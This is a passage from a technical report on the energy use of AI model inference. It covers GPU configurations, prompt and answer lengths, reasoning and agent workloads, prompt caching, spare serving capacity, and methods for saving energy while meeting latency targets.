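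NVIDIA's NVL72 racks avoid much of this problem by joining 72 GPUs with fast links. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis compared them with eight-GPU B200 servers running DeepSeek R1. During decoding, the rack could spread the model's experts across up to 32 GPUs, while the servers could use only eight (*InferenceX Research*). At 125 tokens a second for each user, the rack produced up to 4.4 times as much text per GPU (*GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*).

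For another large model, Kimi K2.5, SemiAnalysis measured about 12,500 tokens a second per GPU on the rack and about 4,000 on B200 servers, with each user getting roughly 30 tokens a second on both. The rack was handling 2,048 to 4,096 requests at once, while the servers' output stopped rising at around 64. These figures don't measure energy, but tripling the output per GPU lowers the energy per token unless each GPU also draws three times the power, which is unlikely for chips of the same generation.

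Wide set-ups also waste energy when the work is uneven. In Chung and colleagues' tests of Qwen 3 Coder 480B, a software limitation prevented the 8-bit version from splitting every request across all the GPUs during attention, so each GPU handled different requests. Some GPUs got much longer texts than others, and at every step the faster GPUs waited for the slowest one. The 8-bit version took more time and energy than the 16-bit version at every batch size.

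### Newer GPUs usually win, but not under every target

The best number of GPUs also depends on which GPUs the provider has. Chung and colleagues compared the lowest-energy set-ups on H100s and B200s that met the same limit on median time between tokens, using limits of 50, 100 and 250 milliseconds. The B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons, with a median saving of 35%. The largest saving was 82%, for Qwen 3 235B on hard science questions.

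The notable exceptions came under the tightest limit, 50 milliseconds, which gives a user about 15 words a second:

| Model | H100 set-up | B200 set-up | Energy on the H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 30B Thinking | 2 GPUs, batch 128 | 1 GPU, batch 64 | 53% less |
| Qwen 3 235B Instruct, 8-bit | 8 GPUs, batch 192 | 2 GPUs, batch 64 | 33% less |

A B200's large memory lets a model run on fewer GPUs, which avoids communication between them. Under a tight time limit, though, time restricts the batch size before memory does. A larger group of H100s shares the work of each step, so it can process more requests at once within 50 milliseconds, and here the larger batch saved more energy than the newer chip did. The 53% saving for the H100s is uncertain, because the same paper gives the B200's worst result overall as 53% more energy than the H100, which would be a 35% saving for the H100s.

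A median saving of 35% means about 1.5 times as many tokens per joule. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* advertises a much larger gain, with GB300 racks delivering up to 25 times the performance per watt of the H100's generation on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The two figures can both be true because NVIDIA's is the largest gap for one very large model on a 72-GPU rack, while the 35% is the middle result for many models on ordinary servers. A provider that runs a mid-sized model on one or two GPUs should expect a saving closer to 35%.

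### Choosing from the time–energy curve

Since the answer changes with the model, the GPU and the latency target, a provider has to measure its own options. Chung and colleagues built a procedure for this into their 2025 benchmark, and it works for choosing the number of GPUs as well as the batch size:

1. Set the latency target according to what users need, such as reading speed for a chat service.
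2. For each type and number of GPUs, run the model at increasing batch sizes with realistic prompts. Plot the time between tokens on the horizontal axis and the energy per token on the vertical axis. Each number of GPUs gives one curve, which generally slopes down to the right as the batch grows.
3. Draw a vertical line at the target and discard every point to the right of it. Also discard batches larger than the service's traffic can fill.
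4. Take the lowest point that remains on any of the curves.

The right-hand end of each curve shows the least energy that number of GPUs can achieve. If that end is well to the left of the target, memory is limiting the batch, and another GPU may help. If the curve reaches the target before memory is full, the provider can loosen the target or look for a faster set-up that can run a larger batch within the target.

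In the benchmark's example, a chatbot running Llama 3.1 8B has a target of 100 milliseconds per token. The set-up that meets this target with the least energy takes 77 milliseconds per token and uses 44% less energy per answer than the fastest set-up. Some of the best set-ups for this model used A100s and others used H100s, so a provider that tested only its newest GPUs would have missed some of them.

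The curves should use the same latency measure as the provider's promise to users, which is usually stricter than the median gap between tokens used in Chung and colleagues' comparison of the H100 and B200. The chosen point also has to meet any target for time to first token, which is not plotted on the curve.

The set-up that uses the least energy almost always has the lowest carbon footprint, even after counting the emissions from making the hardware. Shi and colleagues found that including manufacturing changed the best choice in only 4 of 882 settings. However, in some pairs of set-ups, the one that used less energy had the larger footprint. With low-carbon French electricity, Gemma 4 26B used about 1.2 joules less per request on one H100 than on four, but its total carbon footprint was smaller on four. The four GPUs spent less GPU time on each request, so each request carried a smaller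 share of the emissions from making them.

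## How do the lengths of prompts and answers change the footprint?

Longer prompts and answers raise the energy of a request in three ways. The GPU has to process every token of the prompt during prefill. A longer text also needs a larger KV cache, which leaves memory for fewer other requests, so fewer requests share each reading of the weights. Finally, every extra token of the answer needs another decode step. Each step also uses more energy per token when the batch is smaller, so an answer ten times as long can take twenty-five times the energy.

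### Why long prompts are not cheap

In the example of a 70-billion-parameter model, processing a prompt token takes 140 billion operations, the same as generating an output token. But the GPU can process thousands of prompt tokens together, reading the weights once for all of them. With the energy figures used earlier, a prompt token uses about 0.07 joules for arithmetic and 0.007 joules for static power, or roughly 0.08 joules in total.

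The energy a prompt token takes relative to an output token depends on the batch size. When one H100 serves a single request, an output token takes 8.7 joules, about a hundred times as much as a prompt token. On two H100s with a full batch of 275 requests, an output token takes 0.14 joules, less than twice as much as a prompt token. The prompt's share of the energy therefore grows as a provider batches requests better, and the common belief that prompts use almost no energy is true only of poorly filled GPUs.

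Very long prompts also need more arithmetic per token. Attention compares each token with all the tokens before it, so its arithmetic grows with the square of the prompt length. For this model, attention adds about 9% to the prefill arithmetic of a 10,000-token prompt and about 64% to that of a 68,000-token prompt.

Then there is the memory. With contexts of 1,000 tokens, two H100s hold 275 requests. At 10,000 tokens each cache takes 3.3 GB, and the same 90 GB of free memory holds 27. A decode step still takes about 24 milliseconds, because the GPUs read just as much data, but it now produces a tenth as many tokens. The table compares two requests with answers of equal length:

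| | 850-token prompt, 300-token answer | 9,850-token prompt, 300-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that fit on two H100s | 275 | 27 |
| Energy for prefill | 66 J | 830 J |
| Energy per output token | 0.14 J | 0.79 J |
| Energy for the whole answer | 42 J | 240 J |
| Total | 108 J | 1,070 J |

The longer prompt raises the energy use tenfold. Most of the increase comes from prefill, but generating the same 300 tokens also takes almost six times as much energy. These totals cover only the GPUs and assume they do arithmetic at full speed. Real GPUs run slower, so actual prefill would take more energy.

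### The same effects in a benchmark

Oviedo and colleagues list speeds for Llama 3.1 405B on eight H100s at many combinations of prompt and answer length, mostly from NVIDIA's tests. As before, the speeds count only output tokens, so time spent on the prompt lowers them. At the node power of 7.14 kW used earlier, and before any building overhead, the speeds translate into these figures:

| Prompt tokens | Answer tokens | Output tokens per second | Energy per request |
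|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 128 | 3,732 | 0.07 Wh |
| 2,048 | 128 | 449 | 0.57 Wh |
| 128 | 2,048 | 4,572 | 0.89 Wh |
| 128 | 4,096 | 2,911 | 2.8 Wh |
| 500 | 2,000 | 3,662 | 1.1 Wh |
| 5,000 | 500 | 579 | 1.7 Wh |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 370 | 10.7 Wh |

A request with 5,000 tokens in and 500 out uses 1.7 Wh, while one with 500 in and 2,000 out uses 1.1 Wh and gives the user four times as much text. The gap is less certain than it appears in the table, because the other source in the same dataset lists lower speeds for both requests, and at those speeds they use 2.1 and 1.9 Wh.

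In the same table, lengthening the prompt from 128 tokens to 2,048, with the answer fixed at 128, adds about 0.9 joules per added token. Lengthening the answer by the same amount adds about 1.5 joules per added token. A prompt token therefore uses about 60% as much energy as an answer token in these tests, close to the ratio in the 70-billion-parameter example.

At those rates per token, a request with 20,000 tokens in and 2,000 out should use about 6 Wh. It uses 10.7 Wh, probably because the batch is smaller and attention requires more computation. Energy also grows faster than the length of the answer, more than tripling when the answer doubles from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens.

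NVIDIA tested still longer prompts on eight H200s in August 2024. With answers of 2,048 tokens, the node generated 320 tokens a second for prompts of 32,768 tokens and 71.5 for prompts of 120,000. If that node also draws 7.14 kW, a request with the longer prompt uses about 57 Wh. The estimate assumes constant power draw, which is a simplification because prefill uses the GPU's arithmetic units more heavily than decode does.

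Footprints vary less across everyday tasks than in these tests, but still widely. On the same model and hardware, Shi and colleagues found up to a 23.8-fold difference in impact per request between the shortest chats and the longest document summaries. Their median chat had a 31-token prompt and a 243-token answer, while their median code completion had a 691-token prompt and a 3-token answer. Code completion generally had the larger footprint, so an estimate based only on answer length would rank the two tasks in the wrong order.

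### Reasoning makes answers longer and each token dearer

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and the user may see little of that text. Chung and colleagues compared problem solving with reasoning switched on against ordinary conversation with it off, running each model on B200 GPUs in its lowest-energy set-up. Problem solving produced about ten times as many output tokens per response on average (6,988 against 717) but used 25 times as much energy (4,625 joules against 184).

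Those averages mix many models. Qwen 3 32B can run with reasoning on or off, so it gives a cleaner comparison:

| Qwen 3 32B on one B200 | Conversation | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|
| Average output tokens | 627 | 7,035 |
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 |
| Energy per token at batch 128 | 0.209 J | 0.312 J |
| Energy per token at largest batch | 0.151 J | 0.312 J |
| Energy per response | 95 J | 2,192 J |

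The 23-fold difference in energy comes from three factors. Problem solving produces 11 times as many tokens as conversation. At the same batch size, each token takes 1.5 times as much energy because the GPU reads longer caches. Conversation also runs in batches four times as large, which saves 28% of the energy per token. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning on a given question, because the problems were harder than the conversations.

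Oviedo and colleagues simulated a similar shift for models of more than 200 billion parameters. When the median answer grew from 300 to 5,000 tokens, the median energy rose 13-fold, from 0.31 Wh to 3.91 Wh. That rise is less than proportional to the added length, whereas Chung and colleagues measured a more than proportional rise. The measurements are the better guide here because the simulation assumes a constant speed for answers beyond 4,000 tokens and so leaves out the effect of the growing cache. Oviedo and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes their figures for long answers too low.

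### Agents read far more than they write

An agent may call a model dozens of times to carry out one request. A coding agent, for example, opens a file or runs a test, adds the result to the text so far, and sends it all back to the model to find out what to do next, so the prompt grows with every call.

The largest dataset on prompt and answer lengths comes from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) analysed a sample of its traffic from the first week of June 2026, with 13.5 million sessions and 761 million model calls. The median prompt was 68,000 tokens long and the median output was 247. For comparison, they cite an earlier study of ordinary text requests with medians of 750 and 105.

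Each user message triggered an average of 6.6 model calls, which together processed 582,500 input tokens and generated about 4,000 output tokens. The output count excludes reasoning tokens, so the models generated more than that. Half of all sessions had 15 calls or fewer, but the average was 41 because a minority ran for hours.

Repeated failures account for some of the longest runs. In 9% of turns (a turn is one user message and all the work that follows it), commands or builds kept failing and the agent kept retrying. The median such turn had 36 calls, each with more than 80,000 prompt tokens, including the accumulated error messages. In a chat, a failed request usually ends with an error message, and the user decides whether to try again.

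*TraceLab* (2026), a smaller dataset from the SyFI research group at the University of Washington, shows similar behaviour in two other coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each user request led to an average of 8.8 rounds of model and tool use, and 88% of model calls responded to a tool rather than to a person. The number of user messages is therefore a poor measure of how much work an agent service does.

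### How prompt caching avoids most of the reading

Coding agents would use far more energy if a GPU had to process each of those prompts from the beginning. Most of each prompt repeats the previous one, so providers use *prompt caching*, the reuse of a finished request's KV cache for a later prompt with the same opening. They can keep these caches in GPU memory, in ordinary memory or on solid-state drives (SSDs), which hold far more.

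Loading a stored context is much faster than computing it. *Cache Your Prompt When It's Green* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3 70B on four L40 GPUs took an average of 1.7 seconds to produce the first token without caching, while loading a stored context took 0.03 seconds. Providers pass on part of the benefit to customers, and *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) cites price cuts of up to 90% for cached input.

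Stored keys and values can be reused only if the new prompt matches the old one from the first token, because each token's keys and values depend on everything before it. Changing a date at the top of a prompt makes the stored keys and values for all the text below it useless. A different model cannot use them either.

In the Copilot data, the median call had 68,000 tokens, of which 63,000 were cached. Copilot runs other models, but the 70-billion-parameter model can give a rough estimate of the energy this saves. Prefilling all 68,000 tokens from scratch would take about 8,600 joules. Prefilling only the last 5,000 takes about 900 joules, including attention to all the earlier text.

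Caching does not shrink the context during decode. A 68,000-token cache takes 22 GB, so eight H100s have room for 25 such requests instead of the 1,740 that fit with 1,000-token contexts. Each output token then takes about 3.2 joules instead of 0.12, so writing 247 tokens adds 800 joules, nearly as much as prefilling the new text. The whole call uses about 1,700 joules with caching and 9,400 without. Six or seven cached calls, the average for one Copilot turn, would use about 3 Wh of GPU energy, roughly a hundred times as much as the short request in the first table.

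Even with excellent caching, an agent has plenty of new text to process, such as files it has just opened and the output of its commands. The current version of SyFI's dataset contains 114.2 billion input tokens, of which 109.2 billion came from caches. The remaining 5 billion are about 13 times the 0.39 billion output tokens.

### What breaks the cache

Hit rates (the share of prompt tokens that come from the cache) are high in other services too. *RTP-LLM* (2026) reports up to 80–90% in three Alibaba applications, including a chat service and a customer service system. But these rates depend on what happened just before each call.

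Liu and colleagues found an average cache hit rate of 45% for the first call after a user's message, 86% for the second and 92% to 94% from the third onwards. The first call's rate is low mainly because of the user's pause before the message. The median hit rate was at least 95% after gaps of less than two minutes, about 70% after two to ten minutes and 5% or less after longer gaps, which suggests that the servers delete caches left unused for a few minutes.

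*TokTier* (2026) reports a slower decline for the Claude Code and Codex sessions. The average cached share was 96% after less than a minute, 58% after 15 to 60 minutes and 17% after more than an hour. Some services evidently keep caches longer than others. In the 70-billion-parameter example, prefill uses 8,600 joules instead of 900 if the developer returns after the cache has been deleted.

Switching models has an even larger effect. The average hit rate on the first call after a switch was 8%. Users chose some of the switches, but in automatic mode the service moved sessions to another model, mainly when the current one had reached its usage limits. A provider that balances load this way has to account for the computation used by the repeated prefill.

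### When the storage outweighs the saving

Storing context for longer avoids more prefill but requires more drives, and making them causes emissions. According to Tian and colleagues, keeping 1,000 tokens of context for each of a million prompts takes more than 300 TB with Llama 3 70B. In their test server, 16 TB of SSDs accounted for 480 kg of embodied CO2 equivalent, or 77% of the server's embodied emissions, compared with 106 kg for the four GPUs.

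The effect of the full 16 TB cache on total emissions depended on the carbon intensity of the electricity. At 1.5 prompts a second, the cache cut emissions by 7.5% on the MISO grid in the central United States, which averages 485 g/kWh, but raised them by 16.5% in France, at 33 g/kWh. Caching was also less beneficial at low request rates, because the drives' emissions accumulate whether or not anyone reuses the stored data.

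Tian and colleagues assume 30 kg of embodied emissions per terabyte of storage and a life of five years, which comes to 0.7 g per hour. One terabyte holds the caches of about 3 million tokens for Llama 3 70B. At the earlier estimate of 0.08 joules per prompt token, prefilling them all once takes about 65 Wh, which causes 2.2 g of emissions in France and 32 g on the MISO grid. By this rough calculation, the storage avoids as much carbon as it adds if the service reuses about a third of its contents every hour in France, or about 2% on MISO.

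Coding agents easily pass both thresholds while working, since the median gap between model calls within a turn was 1.2 seconds in the Copilot data. Caches that a provider keeps for hours in case a user comes back may not pass them.

Tian and colleagues built a system called GreenCache to adjust the storage. Each hour it forecasts the request rate and the carbon intensity, then picks the cache size with the lowest expected emissions that still lets 90% of requests meet their latency targets. When it has to delete something, it removes the entry with the lowest score:

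> score = tokens reused × number of reuses ÷ (size × age)

One test compared GreenCache with a cache kept permanently at 16 TB, using Llama 3 70B and a day of simulated conversations. Emissions in France fell by 15.1% on average and by 25.3% in the best hour, when GreenCache used 15 TB less storage. In California, where electricity causes more emissions, the reduction was at most 6.9%. Running without a cache sometimes produced even lower emissions but often missed the latency targets.

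These savings depend on counting manufacturing emissions only for the storage a service reserves, which assumes that another customer will use whatever it gives up. If the drives would otherwise sit empty in the same server, shrinking the cache adds prefill without avoiding any manufacturing emissions. The manufacturing emissions per terabyte are also uncertain. Tian and colleagues tested values up to 90 kg, three times their main assumption, and GreenCache's saving on the Spanish grid then rose to as much as 25%. Their prompts stopped at 8,000 tokens, so the percentages are weak evidence about agents with contexts many times longer.

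### Who decides how long the text is

When a user types one sentence into an assistant, the model may receive thousands of tokens. The provider puts a *system prompt* before the user's text, which contains instructions for the model and often descriptions of its tools. System prompts made up 14% of the average Copilot call, or about 8,000 tokens, while conversation history made up 48% and tool calls 28%. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) also describes the software that controls an agent as a major source of overhead, because it adds its own text to the context and makes extra model calls.

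Providers also set a maximum context length and decide what happens when a session approaches it. The software can cut off the oldest text or have the model summarize the history, which is called *compaction*. Compaction occurred in only 7.8% of Copilot sessions, but those sessions accounted for 44% of all tokens. It typically removed 73% of the prompt, so every later call had less text to process.

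But writing the summary also uses energy, because the model has to read the full history first. This step took a median of 22% of the turn's running time. The new prompt then no longer matches the cache, and the hit rate on the next call fell by a median of 66 percentage points. Compaction can therefore save energy only if enough calls follow it. Liu and colleagues had no energy measurements, so how many calls it takes to break even in real sessions is unknown.

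Providers, sometimes together with users, also control how long a model reasons. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that turning reasoning off, in models that allow it, can cut the energy of a query fivefold or more because the answers are shorter. They also cite methods that shorten the output by up to 40% while keeping good accuracy. If a provider turns reasoning on by default, it stays on for everyone who never changes the settings.

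For prompt caching, the equivalent setting is how long an unused cache is kept. The default for Claude models is five minutes, according to Liu and colleagues. They suggest predicting how long each user will be away and sending a small request just before the cache expires if the user is likely to return soon afterward. This renews the cache and avoids a full prefill, but the request is wasted if the user doesn't return in time.

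Users decide what to attach, how much to ask for and whether to continue an old conversation or start a new one. Their habits vary widely. The median was 23,000 tokens per turn for Copilot users who only asked questions and never triggered any tools, and 1.1 million for those who handed over long tasks. Even 23,000 tokens is far more than most people would type, and the software probably added much of that text.

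## Why do providers keep more machines running than average demand needs?

Providers keep spare machines running because demand for a cloud model changes faster than they can load the model onto another server, and because latency targets usually cover even the slowest few per cent of requests. They also need spare machines to cover breakdowns and to keep rarely used models ready. This spare capacity adds roughly 10% to 20% to the electricity used per answer in a large, well-run service, and can double it in a small service with irregular traffic.

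### Queues grow long before machines are full

Suppose a GPU does only prefill and takes an average of 0.1 seconds per prompt, roughly the time for 1,400 tokens on the 70-billion-parameter model used earlier. It can then process ten prompts a second. If nine arrive per second on average, its *utilization*, the share of its capacity in use, is 90%. But fifteen prompts arrive in some seconds and five in others, and the GPU can't use a quiet second to process prompts that haven't arrived yet.

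Queueing theory gives the wait for the simplest case, in which prompts arrive independently at random and processing times vary widely around their average:

> average wait = processing time × utilization ÷ (1 − utilization)
>
> wait of the slowest 1% = at least processing time × ln(100 × utilization) ÷ (1 − utilization)

| Utilization | Average wait | Slowest 1% wait at least |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 s | 0.8 s |
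| 80% | 0.4 s | 2.2 s |
| 90% | 0.9 s | 4.5 s |
| 95% | 1.9 s | 9.1 s |
| 99% | 9.9 s | 46 s |

Raising utilization from 90% to 99% gets 10% more work out of the GPU and makes the average wait eleven times as long.

A target for the slowest requests is much harder to meet than one for the average. This GPU can run at 95% utilization if the average wait has to stay under 2 seconds, but at only 78% if 99% of prompts must wait no more than 2 seconds. The stricter target requires about a fifth more GPUs for the same traffic. Loosening the limit to 10 seconds for 99% of prompts would allow this GPU to run at 95% again. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba's internal target for the first token is 10 seconds.

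Sharing a queue among more GPUs also shortens the wait. When ten such GPUs share one queue at 90% utilization, a prompt waits only if all ten are busy, and the average wait falls from 0.9 seconds to 0.07. The ten could run at almost 98% utilization and still meet the 2-second limit. A big provider would need hardly any spare capacity if prompts arrived independently and at a steady average rate, as the formulas assume, but real prompts don't.

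### Daily peaks and sudden bursts

*ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.54 billion requests to Alibaba's cloud service. Load peaked in the afternoon and dropped sharply in the early morning. Over shorter periods, requests often clustered more tightly than random arrivals would. A few large customers caused most of these bursts, probably in part because their programs submit many requests at once. A role-playing service, where people type to a chatbot, showed no such bursts on the day studied.

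They also tested how much capacity the bursts require by measuring how many copies of a 14-billion-parameter model it took to serve ten minutes of real traffic (30,000 requests). In 99% of cases, the first token had to arrive within 2.25 seconds, and gaps between tokens could last at most half a second. Simplified test traffic with the same overall statistics suggested 12 copies, but the real traffic needed 24. The additional 12 handled clusters of requests and shifts in request length that didn't show up in the overall statistics.

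Serving customers in many time zones evens out much of the daily cycle in demand, which reduces the capacity a provider needs for afternoons, but it does little about bursts that last a few seconds. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FineServe*, studied 1.48 billion requests to a global marketplace for AI models and found no pronounced daily pattern in the number of requests. However, the busiest 5% of seconds still carried at least 9.5% of an hour's requests, and up to 18% for small models at certain times, so traffic in those seconds was about two to four times the average.

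Capacity for such a burst has to be running already, with the model in memory, because loading the model onto another machine takes too long. Vadari (2026), in *The Model Parking Tax*, measured 30 seconds to load a model of only 7 billion parameters on an H100, and about 11 seconds on two other types of GPU. Both times are well over a first-token limit of 2 seconds. Daily peaks are easier to handle because the provider can predict them and load extra copies in advance.

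### Models that few people use

*Aegaeon* reports that 94% of 779 models in Alibaba's marketplace received 1.35% of the requests but occupied 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs. On average, a GPU reserved for one of these models handled about a sixteenth as many requests as one serving a popular model.

Sharing a GPU among several such models is harder than it sounds, because answers take a long time to write. If requests arrive at random, the chance that a model is working on at least one of them is

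> 1 − e^(−requests per second × seconds per request)

Xiang and colleagues use averages from Alibaba's service of one request every 27 seconds and about 17 seconds per request. A model with that little traffic is still busy nearly half the time, but it usually has just one request in its batch. Rarely used models therefore waste energy both when idle and when serving requests. The researchers' system, *Aegaeon*, switches models between tokens so that several can share a GPU.

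The alternative is to unload a model when nobody is using it. Vadari gives a break-even time for this:

> break-even time = power while loading × loading time ÷ extra power of keeping the model loaded

Loading the 7-billion-parameter model onto an H100 takes 30 seconds at an assumed 100 to 300 watts, and keeping it loaded takes an extra 50 watts. Unloading it therefore saves energy if the next request is more than one to three minutes away. For a model that gets a request every ten minutes, unloading would clearly save energy, but providers keep such models in memory to meet latency targets, because every user would otherwise wait an extra half a minute for an answer.

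### Breakdowns, and the case for spare capacity

Hardware fails, and sometimes a whole data centre goes offline. A provider that runs a service from three equal data centres, and wants to keep it running if one goes offline, can load each to no more than two thirds of its capacity. With ten, the limit rises to 90%.

Spare capacity also determines how quickly a service recovers from an outage. Suppose a service stops for ten minutes and all its users keep waiting. At 95% utilization, it restarts with a queue that would take 9.5 minutes to clear at full capacity. But new requests still use 95% of that capacity, so clearing the queue with the remaining 5% takes more than three hours. At 75% utilization, clearing the queue takes half an hour.

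Elsworth and colleagues count the energy used by Google's reserve machines in each prompt's footprint because they consider those machines essential for keeping the service available. Alibaba also runs more GPUs than the minimum, to cover peaks in demand and faults. Removing all of this reserve would lower the footprint of an answer on an ordinary day, but users would face long waits or get no answer when demand peaked or machines failed.

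### How much energy the spare capacity uses

According to Vadari, an H100 draws about 72 watts with no program running and about 122 watts once a program has started using it, whatever the size of the model. The GPU uses the extra 50 watts to hold its clock at full speed so it can respond quickly, and a recent NVIDIA driver setting removes nearly all of this extra draw.

Eight loaded H100s would draw about 1 kW in total while idle. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a whole idle server draws 2.7 kW, so processors, fans and other parts account for most of the idle power.

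Oviedo and colleagues estimate what all this adds to a large fleet's energy. Their factor has three parts:

1. **Varying load.** Demand moves between 50% and 100% of capacity over the day and averages 75%. A server draws 2.7 kW when idle and 11.3 kW at full load, so at 75% it draws 2.7 + 0.75 × 8.6 = 9.15 kW. If servers were always full, the same work would take 0.75 × 11.3 = 8.48 kW. The ratio is 1.08.
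2. **Networking.** Switches take about 8% of peak power in an NVIDIA reference design, which the researchers round up to a factor of 1.10.
3. **Redundancy.** Reserve servers for failures and traffic spikes add another 1.10.

Multiplied together, these give 1.31. Only the parts for load and redundancy concern spare capacity, and they come to 1.19.

The 75% average is an assumption, and a favourable one. The table repeats the calculation for other loads, with the same idle and peak power. These are calculated figures, not measurements:

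| Average load | Factor for load | With networking and redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| 75% | 1.08 | 1.31 |
| 50% | 1.24 | 1.50 |
| 30% | 1.56 | 1.88 |
| 10% | 3.15 | 3.81 |

The 300-token answer from the first worked example takes 0.195 Wh on a busy server. It takes 0.26 Wh with the factor of 1.31 and 0.37 Wh at an average load of 30%. Oviedo and colleagues apply the factor only to a fleet's total energy, so their median of 0.31 Wh per query excludes it.

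The factor for load is based on the assumption that a server's power falls linearly with its load. This holds if the provider fills some servers completely and leaves the others idle. If the provider instead spreads the same requests evenly across all of them, every server runs a smaller batch. The measurements of batch size showed that power then falls far less than output, so the real factor would be higher than the one in the table.

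The allowance for redundancy is probably too high. Adding 10% more servers that sit idle at 2.7 kW would raise the fleet's energy use by only 3%. Raising it by 10% would take about one idle server for every three working ones.

### What providers have disclosed

Idle machines account for 10% of the energy in Google's Gemini measurement, but secondary accounts sometimes give 8%, which is the share for building overhead. The two are easy to confuse because both amounts round to 0.02 Wh. Oviedo and colleagues also cite 8% when they justify their allowance for redundancy.

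The 10% covers only idle machines. A machine with a half-empty batch counts as active, and such underuse may consume more of Google's energy than idle machines do. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh for the median prompt across the whole fleet but 0.10 Wh in the most efficient tenth of data centres, a difference that Elsworth and colleagues link to higher utilization. This 0.04 Wh gap is twice the energy of the idle machines, although differences in hardware may explain some of it. Better utilization also cut Google's energy per prompt by a factor of 1.4 between May 2024 and May 2025.

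*Day 6*, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives more detail than most providers publish. It covers the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, when DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models ran on an average of 226.75 servers and a peak of 278, each with eight H800 GPUs. The company used all its servers to run the service during the day and moved some to research and training at night. Keeping 278 servers on the service around the clock would have taken 23% more server time. The reassigned GPUs still used electricity, but for other useful work.

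In those 24 hours, the service read 608 billion input tokens, 56% of them from a cache, and wrote 168 billion output tokens. It averaged about 8,600 output tokens a second per server, counting the servers for both prefill and decode. The benchmark that Oviedo and colleagues use for R1 gives 1,300 tokens a second on ten H100s, or about 1,040 on eight. The service therefore produced roughly eight times as much per GPU as a fully loaded test machine, even though its demand was uneven. It achieved this partly by pooling requests across 144 GPUs for decode, and each user received only 20 to 22 tokens a second.

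Alibaba's figures show the other extreme. Among the models it later moved to its new Aegaeon system, GPU utilization had averaged 13.3% on a replica of the least busy model and 33.9% on a replica of the busiest. After the move, utilization averaged 48.1%, and the number of GPUs serving these models fell from 1,192 to 213. Most of the models had very little traffic, so the low starting figures are a poor guide to utilization on Alibaba's popular models.

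In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) measured how much energy GPUs use while they have a program loaded but nothing to do. They monitored 756 GPUs in an academic cluster for 31 days. In long-running jobs that served models to users, the GPUs used 48% of their energy in this idle state, so each answer took nearly twice the energy used in active time alone.

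They then replayed traffic based on records from OpenAI, Qwen and Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the share ranged from 7% to 65%. The upper end is probably too high for a large commercial service. The replays used a fixed number of GPUs, whereas many providers add and remove machines as demand changes. The replays also used the L40S, which Vadari measured drawing 29% of its maximum power with a model loaded but idle, compared with 17% for an H100.

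There is less evidence about ordinary companies that run their own models. Uptime Intelligence (2025), the research arm of a data-centre advisory body, reported that GPU servers used for training are in operation only 80% of the time, and expected a lower figure for serving because demand is harder to predict. Smolaks (2025), in *GPU power management is a work in progress*, found that GPU servers have the same low utilization and high idle power as traditional company IT.

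Uptime Intelligence's *The problem with energy per token* (2026) points out that the same cluster can produce very different amounts of text depending on its configuration and use. Uptime Intelligence's companion piece, *Interactive AI token energy and carbon tool* (2026), adds that published efficiency figures often come from highly optimized machines running near full load, while companies may have uneven demand and long idle periods.

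The criticism is fair for a company with a few servers and office-hours traffic, and the table above suggests how large the error could be. It applies less to the biggest services. DeepSeek's output per GPU was far above the benchmark, so a benchmark figure can also be too pessimistic. For either kind of service, an energy-per-token figure is hard to use unless the average load is reported with it.

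### Idle machines also carry embodied emissions

Making a server causes the same emissions whether the server is then busy or idle. If a provider's servers run at 75% of capacity on average, each answer's share of these embodied emissions is 1.33 times what it would be at full capacity. At 30%, it is 3.3 times as much. Electricity per answer rises much less, by factors of 1.08 and 1.56 in the calculation above, because an idle server draws less power than a busy one.

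Idle machines can therefore make up a much larger share of the hardware than of the energy use. If an idle machine draws a third of the power of a busy one (an assumption, since Google doesn't publish the figure), idle machines account for roughly a quarter of the machine time behind Gemini but only 10% of the energy. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a 36-fold fall in emissions from hardware and Google's own direct sources over one year to fewer machine-hours per prompt. Most of that drop probably came from more efficient models, but keeping machines busier also reduces machine-hours.

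Spare capacity matters most to the total footprint where electricity is clean, because manufacturing then accounts for a larger share of emissions. A company that moves servers to other work at night, as DeepSeek does, can assign part of the emissions from making them to that work. This reduces total emissions only if the company would otherwise have bought more servers for its research and training.

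## How can operators cut energy and still meet latency targets?

Operators can save energy whenever a service runs faster than its latency targets require. They can run fewer servers, slow the GPUs down, use separate machines for prefill and decode, share GPUs among several models, send easy requests to smaller models, or fill quiet hours with work that can wait. Measured energy savings are mostly between 20% and 50%. The largest figures come from comparisons with a cluster that runs at peak size and full speed all day, so an operator that already adjusts its service to demand would save less.

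### Resizing the service as traffic changes

*DynamoLLM* (Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adjusts the number of replicas, the number of GPUs per replica and their clock speed. It sorts requests into nine classes, according to whether the prompt and the answer are each short, medium or long. The answer's length isn't known in advance, so a small language model predicts it and is right 81% of the time. Each class has its own pool of replicas.

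Sorting requests helps because they need different set-ups. With Llama 2 70B on H100s, short prompts with short answers used the least energy on two GPUs at 1.2 GHz, about half of what they used on eight GPUs at 2.0 GHz. Long prompts with long answers met their latency targets only on eight GPUs. A single set-up has to suit the most demanding requests, so it wastes energy on the rest.

The system forecasts traffic from weekly patterns and starts extra servers before it needs them. If requests are about to miss their latency targets, it moves them up the queue, then raises clock speeds to the maximum, then sends waiting requests to other replicas. As a last resort, it drops requests that have waited too long.

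Stojkovic and colleagues replayed an hour of real conversation traffic on H100 servers and compared several versions of the system with a single fixed pool:

| Set-up | GPU energy |
|---|---|
| One fixed pool, eight GPUs per replica, full clock speed | 100% |
| Separate fixed pools, each sized for its own peak | 120% |
| Separate pools, adjusting only the number of replicas | 98% |
| Separate pools, adjusting only the GPUs per replica | 94% |
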